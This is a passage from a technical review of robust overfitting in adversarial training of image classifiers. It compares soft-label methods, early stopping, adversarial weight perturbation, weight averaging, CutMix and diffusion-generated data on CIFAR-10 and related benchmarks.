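Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, measured by how often networks misclassify the image during training, so it needs no cutoff between easy and hard images. TE and calibrated distillation do something similar indirectly, since both give softer targets to images that a network classifies with low confidence.

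*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts the softness of each class's labels to make robustness more equal between classes, not to prevent robust overfitting.

### Does their success confirm the label account?

Both Dong teams take the success of soft labels as support for the view that one-hot labels are wrong for some adversarial examples. But softer targets would reduce memorization even if every label were right, and TE does not distinguish between the two situations. If the running average is 0.6 for both an ambiguous picture of a cat and a clear picture of an unusual cat, the penalty holds both predictions near 0.6, although only the first picture has a questionable label.

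Calibration has the same limitation. KD-AT-Auto needs labels for attacked validation images, but only the original labels are available, and these are noisy according to the mismatch theory. The method therefore measures how often a network's predictions on attacked images match the original labels, not how people would label those images.

The number of unlearnable images also depends on the network. Lee and Chung found 8,979 with the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 with ResNet-18 and 1,559 with WRN-34-10, using the same CIFAR-10 images and labels. If unsuitable labels made these images hard to learn, a larger network shouldn't make most of them learnable. Lee and Chung conclude that smaller networks can't represent the robust features these images require.

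However, larger networks may have memorized more of the images by their most robust epoch. Testing networks on images left out of training would distinguish the two possibilities. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* ran this test on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on these images when trained on them, but about 0% when trained without them. Networks still recognized most easy images that were left out of training. Networks therefore fit the hardest images only by memorizing them, at least with the architecture in that experiment.

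The theory based on features that several classes share can also explain why soft labels help. The successful methods all stop the network from becoming confident about images it can fit only by memorizing, which is a narrower claim than any of these theories. A mismatched label is one possible reason the network has to memorize an image, but a rare pose or a network that is too small would call for the same remedy.

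## Which remedies work without changing the labels?

On CIFAR-10, perturbing the network's weights during training or adding many images nearly eliminates robust overfitting without changing the original images' labels. With 500,000 generated images, the gap in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints shrinks from about 9 points to zero.

These remedies test the explanation that unsuitable one-hot labels cause robust overfitting. If such labels were enough to cause it, the overfitting should persist for as long as the network trains on them.

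### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to use the most robust checkpoint from training. To choose it without using the test set, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and measured robust error on them during training. The ResNet-18 checkpoint they chose had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

Early stopping often sacrifices some natural accuracy, because natural error can keep falling after robust error reaches its minimum. On CIFAR-100, natural error under PGD-AT fell by 1.4 points after the most robust checkpoint, while robust error rose by 6.7 points. The loss in accuracy seems larger for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the early-stopped network had a natural error of 18.2% and the networks that Dong and colleagues trained to the end finished at about 15%. But on CIFAR-100 with Euclidean attacks, natural error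 rose along with robust error, so stopping early improved both.

The result also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Raising the starting rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the lowest robust error on CIFAR-10 from 46.7% to 51.0%. The best checkpoint was also worse with smoother schedules than with a single abrupt drop in the rate.

Early stopping can't distinguish between explanations of robust overfitting, because it ends training before any of the proposed causes has had its full effect.

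### Penalties, augmentation and unlabelled images

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on the same network:

- The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties add the absolute values or the squares of the weights to the loss.
- Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same way.
- Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 photographs that an ordinarily trained classifier has labelled.

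The table gives robust test error under PGD-10, with the best setting they found for each remedy.

| Remedy | Best | Final | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 |
| Semi-supervised training | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 |

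Plain PGD-AT with ResNet-18 ended at about 55% robust error in the Tsinghua team's runs, so the ℓ2 penalty hardly helped. (Rice and colleagues also list 51.4% as the final error with the penalty, but 55.2% agrees with their text and the gap.) Stronger penalties removed the gap, but the network then fitted the training images no better than the test images, and its final robust error was worse.

Only the extra photographs clearly improved on early stopping. Their 6.9-point gap is misleading because robust test error varied by almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after training had converged. Rice and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this variation, which also means the best figure of 40.2% is probably partly due to luck.

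Cutout is the most informative of these remedies for testing the label-based explanation of robust overfitting. It removes most of the gap without changing any labels, although it doesn't improve the best checkpoint. Mixup is a poor test because it also softens the labels.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang extended PGD-AT by adding a worst-case change $v$ to the network's weights:

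$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta+v}(x_i'), y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.005 or 0.01, each layer's weights move by at most 0.5% or 1% of their overall size. For each batch of images, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) works as follows:

1. PGD finds an adversarial example for every image in the batch.
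2. One gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most increases the average loss on these examples.
3. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. It returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them.

The weight perturbation adds only about 8% to training time, because one step in the second stage works about as well as five or ten.

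AWP favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. Suppose a network with one weight has two minima. The first has a training loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and the second has a training loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 4. Ordinary training favours the first because its loss is lower. Shifting the weight by 0.1 adds half the curvature times $0.1^2$, which raises the losses to 0.50 and 0.12, so AWP favours the second even though it fits the training data slightly less well.

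The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 for ResNet-18.

| Dataset and attack | PGD-AT, best | PGD-AT, final | With AWP, best | With AWP, final | Gap in points, without and with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% | 3.22 and 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% | 6.40 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% | 6.06 and 0.94 |
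| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% | 8.87 and 3.25 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% | 1.84 and 4.84 |

On CIFAR-10 with the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack, AWP raised final robust accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a separate comparison with a smaller $\gamma$, it raised the best robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%. In the MLCAT experiments, AWP also nearly closed the gap between best and final robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so the improvement isn't an artifact of PGD. On SVHN with $\ell_2$ attacks, however, AWP widened the gap, though the final network was still more robust than without AWP.

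*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) concludes that AWP helps mainly by reducing robust overfitting, and finds that large weight perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy. AWP also helps less when there is more data. With TRADES on a wide network, it raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.1 points, but by only 0.5 points for a network that also trained on pseudo-labelled photographs. This suggests AWP and extra data partly solve the same problem.

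### Is flatness the reason?

Wu, Xia and Wang found that the loss landscape stayed flat until the best checkpoint, then became sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. Methods with flatter landscapes also had smaller gaps. But the flattest network, which came from early stopping, was not the most robust on test images. Its training ended at a robust training accuracy of about 60%, some 20 points lower than after full training.

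Random weight perturbations also show that a flat minimum is useful only if the network has learned to be robust there. The perturbations had to be as large as the weights themselves to make the loss landscape about as flat as AWP did at $\gamma = 0.005$. At that size, they made training so difficult that both training and test robustness fell.

The theory behind AWP doesn't settle the matter. Wu, Xia and Wang derive an upper bound on robust test error that includes the sharpness of the landscape. Its other main term should be about

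$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\alpha^2 n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of a random change to each weight, relative to the length of the whole weight vector. (They print $\alpha$ where the calculation gives $\alpha^2$.) For $\alpha = 0.005$ and 50,000 training images, this term is about 2.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information at that setting.

Adversarial training seems to make the loss landscape sharper. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) proves that sharpness grows in proportion to the size of a Euclidean attack. The proof requires the loss to be at its minimum for each training example separately, which happens in the paper's model only if all the examples in a class are the same point and the attack moves that point exactly to the origin. The paper's experiments with ResNet-18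 are better evidence, and they also show a sharper landscape and a wider generalization gap under larger attacks.

AWP uses the same one-hot labels as PGD-AT, so these labels alone can't cause robust overfitting, though they could still contribute. AWP keeps the network from fitting its training images very closely, which would limit the damage from both unsuitable labels and rare poses.

### Weight averaging and augmentation

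Weight averaging, which ReBAT also uses, updates a second set of weights $\theta'$ after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta.$$

Training continues with the weights $\theta$, but researchers test the network with their average, $\theta'$. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used $\tau = 0.999$ in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, so the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs, make up 63% of the average. They attribute the benefit to combining several versions of the network that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

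Averaging weights alone doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and lowered the learning rate two-thirds of the way through, so by the end the average no longer reflected the weights from the most robust epochs. The ReBAT experiments also showed a large gap when averaging was combined with the usual drop in learning rate.

Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that averaging would help more if robust accuracy did not fall between the versions of the model being averaged. They tested this with TRADES and several kinds of data augmentation. Without averaging, robust accuracy fell after the learning rate dropped when they used random crops or cutout, but not with mixup or CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a piece of another. With both CutMix and averaging, robust accuracy kept rising until the end of training.

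CutMix with averaging had robust accuracy 3.06 points higher than random crops with averaging, measured against a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack. Mixup gained only 0.91 points, probably because it regularizes the network too strongly. The study's best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.07% robust accuracy without outside data.

CutMix's success is limited evidence against the label account, because CutMix usually also mixes the labels of the two images in proportion to their areas. Both augmentations that stopped the decline therefore soften the labels, while cutout, which did not stop it, leaves them one-hot. Training on CutMix images with only the label of the larger part would show how much the soft labels contribute.

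### Generated images

Extra data gives a cleaner test. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023; a different Wang from the one behind ReBAT) generated extra training images with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise from random pixels step by step. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it added no outside photographs. The team specified the class of each generated image and used that class as its label.

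They trained WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, so the number of updates did not depend on how many generated images they used. When they used generated data, 30% of the images in each epoch were originals. These settings determine how many times each generated image appears in training, which the table shows.

| Generated images | Average appearances of each | Most robust epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Gap in points |
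|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

Longer training then helps again. With 20 million generated images, final robust accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400, with almost no gap. With 1 million generated images, CutMix and the four other augmentation schemes the team tried no longer gave better robustness than ordinary crops and flips.

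The quality of the images also matters. When the diffusion model took 5 steps instead of 20, its images were much less realistic, and training with 1 million of them gave a robust accuracy of 57.78% instead of 63.35%. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, but that amounts to using outside data.

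### What happens to the original images?

The original images and their labels stay in the training set throughout. As the number of generated images rises from 50,000 to 50 million, the gap at 400 epochs falls from 6.86 points to almost zero, even though each original still appears about 120 times. In the 2,400-epoch run, originals make up 20% of each epoch, so each appears about 480 times, compared with 400 times in the 400-epoch run without generated images, which has a gap of 9.7 points.

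The network must therefore have either stopped memorizing the hard originals or memorized them without harm. The first is more likely, because Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy fell as the number of generated images rose. Measuring robust accuracy on the hard originals alone would show which happened.

These experiments used label smoothing with a strength of 0.1, so the labels were not strictly one-hot. But even with smoothing, the run without generated images overfitted badly. With 1 million generated images, turning smoothing off lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 points. In Rebuffi's experiments, 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs also eliminated robust overfitting.

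Clearer images don't explain the result either. For their set of 1 million images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept those that a classifier recognized most confidently, which would tend to remove ambiguous ones. They didn't filter the larger sets, and robust overfitting was still absent.

A defender of the label account can reply that more data makes label noise less harmful. If many similar images have different labels, a network that can't memorize them all has to learn how common each label is, which is the information a soft label would have provided. Dong, Liu and Shang's theory, in which noise causes harm by raising variance, also suggests that more data should help. The success of generated data is therefore compatible with the label account, but only if noisy labels cause harm through memorization.

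### Scaling up

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much robustness can improve with more data and larger networks. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, each image appeared only once, so the networks had little opportunity to memorize it.

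They fitted the test loss under attack with a formula that depends on the number of parameters $P$, the number of images $D$ and the images' FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones:

$$L = \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{k}.$$

The other letters are constants they estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but the third remains however large both become. Poor images raise the second and third terms, so adding more of them can't fully make up for their low quality. With good images, it's best to use extra computation to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

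In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 300 million different generated images. The previous best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, was 71.07%. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

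Robust overfitting is therefore mainly a problem of training repeatedly on a small dataset. In 2025 and 2026, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still found it in models trained on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It remains a practical concern where no good image generator exists, or where training on millions of extra images would take too much compute.

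### Do attacks change the correct label?

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested the central assumption of the mismatch theory, that an attack can make the original label wrong. They showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network, and from the answers they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of all attacked CIFAR-10 test images. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. If the estimate is right, labels that no longer fit account for more than a third of the network's remaining errors.

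This is the most direct evidence that mismatched labels exist at the usual budget. But the study was small, and attacks on very robust networks tend to fool people more than attacks on ordinary ones. A typical PGD-AT network is much less robust, so its share of mismatched labels may be lower.

Even so, the result weakens the case that label mismatch alone causes robust overfitting. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on generated images were also very robust and were attacked with perturbations of the same size, so many of their labels were probably mismatched too, but they kept their robustness until the end of training.
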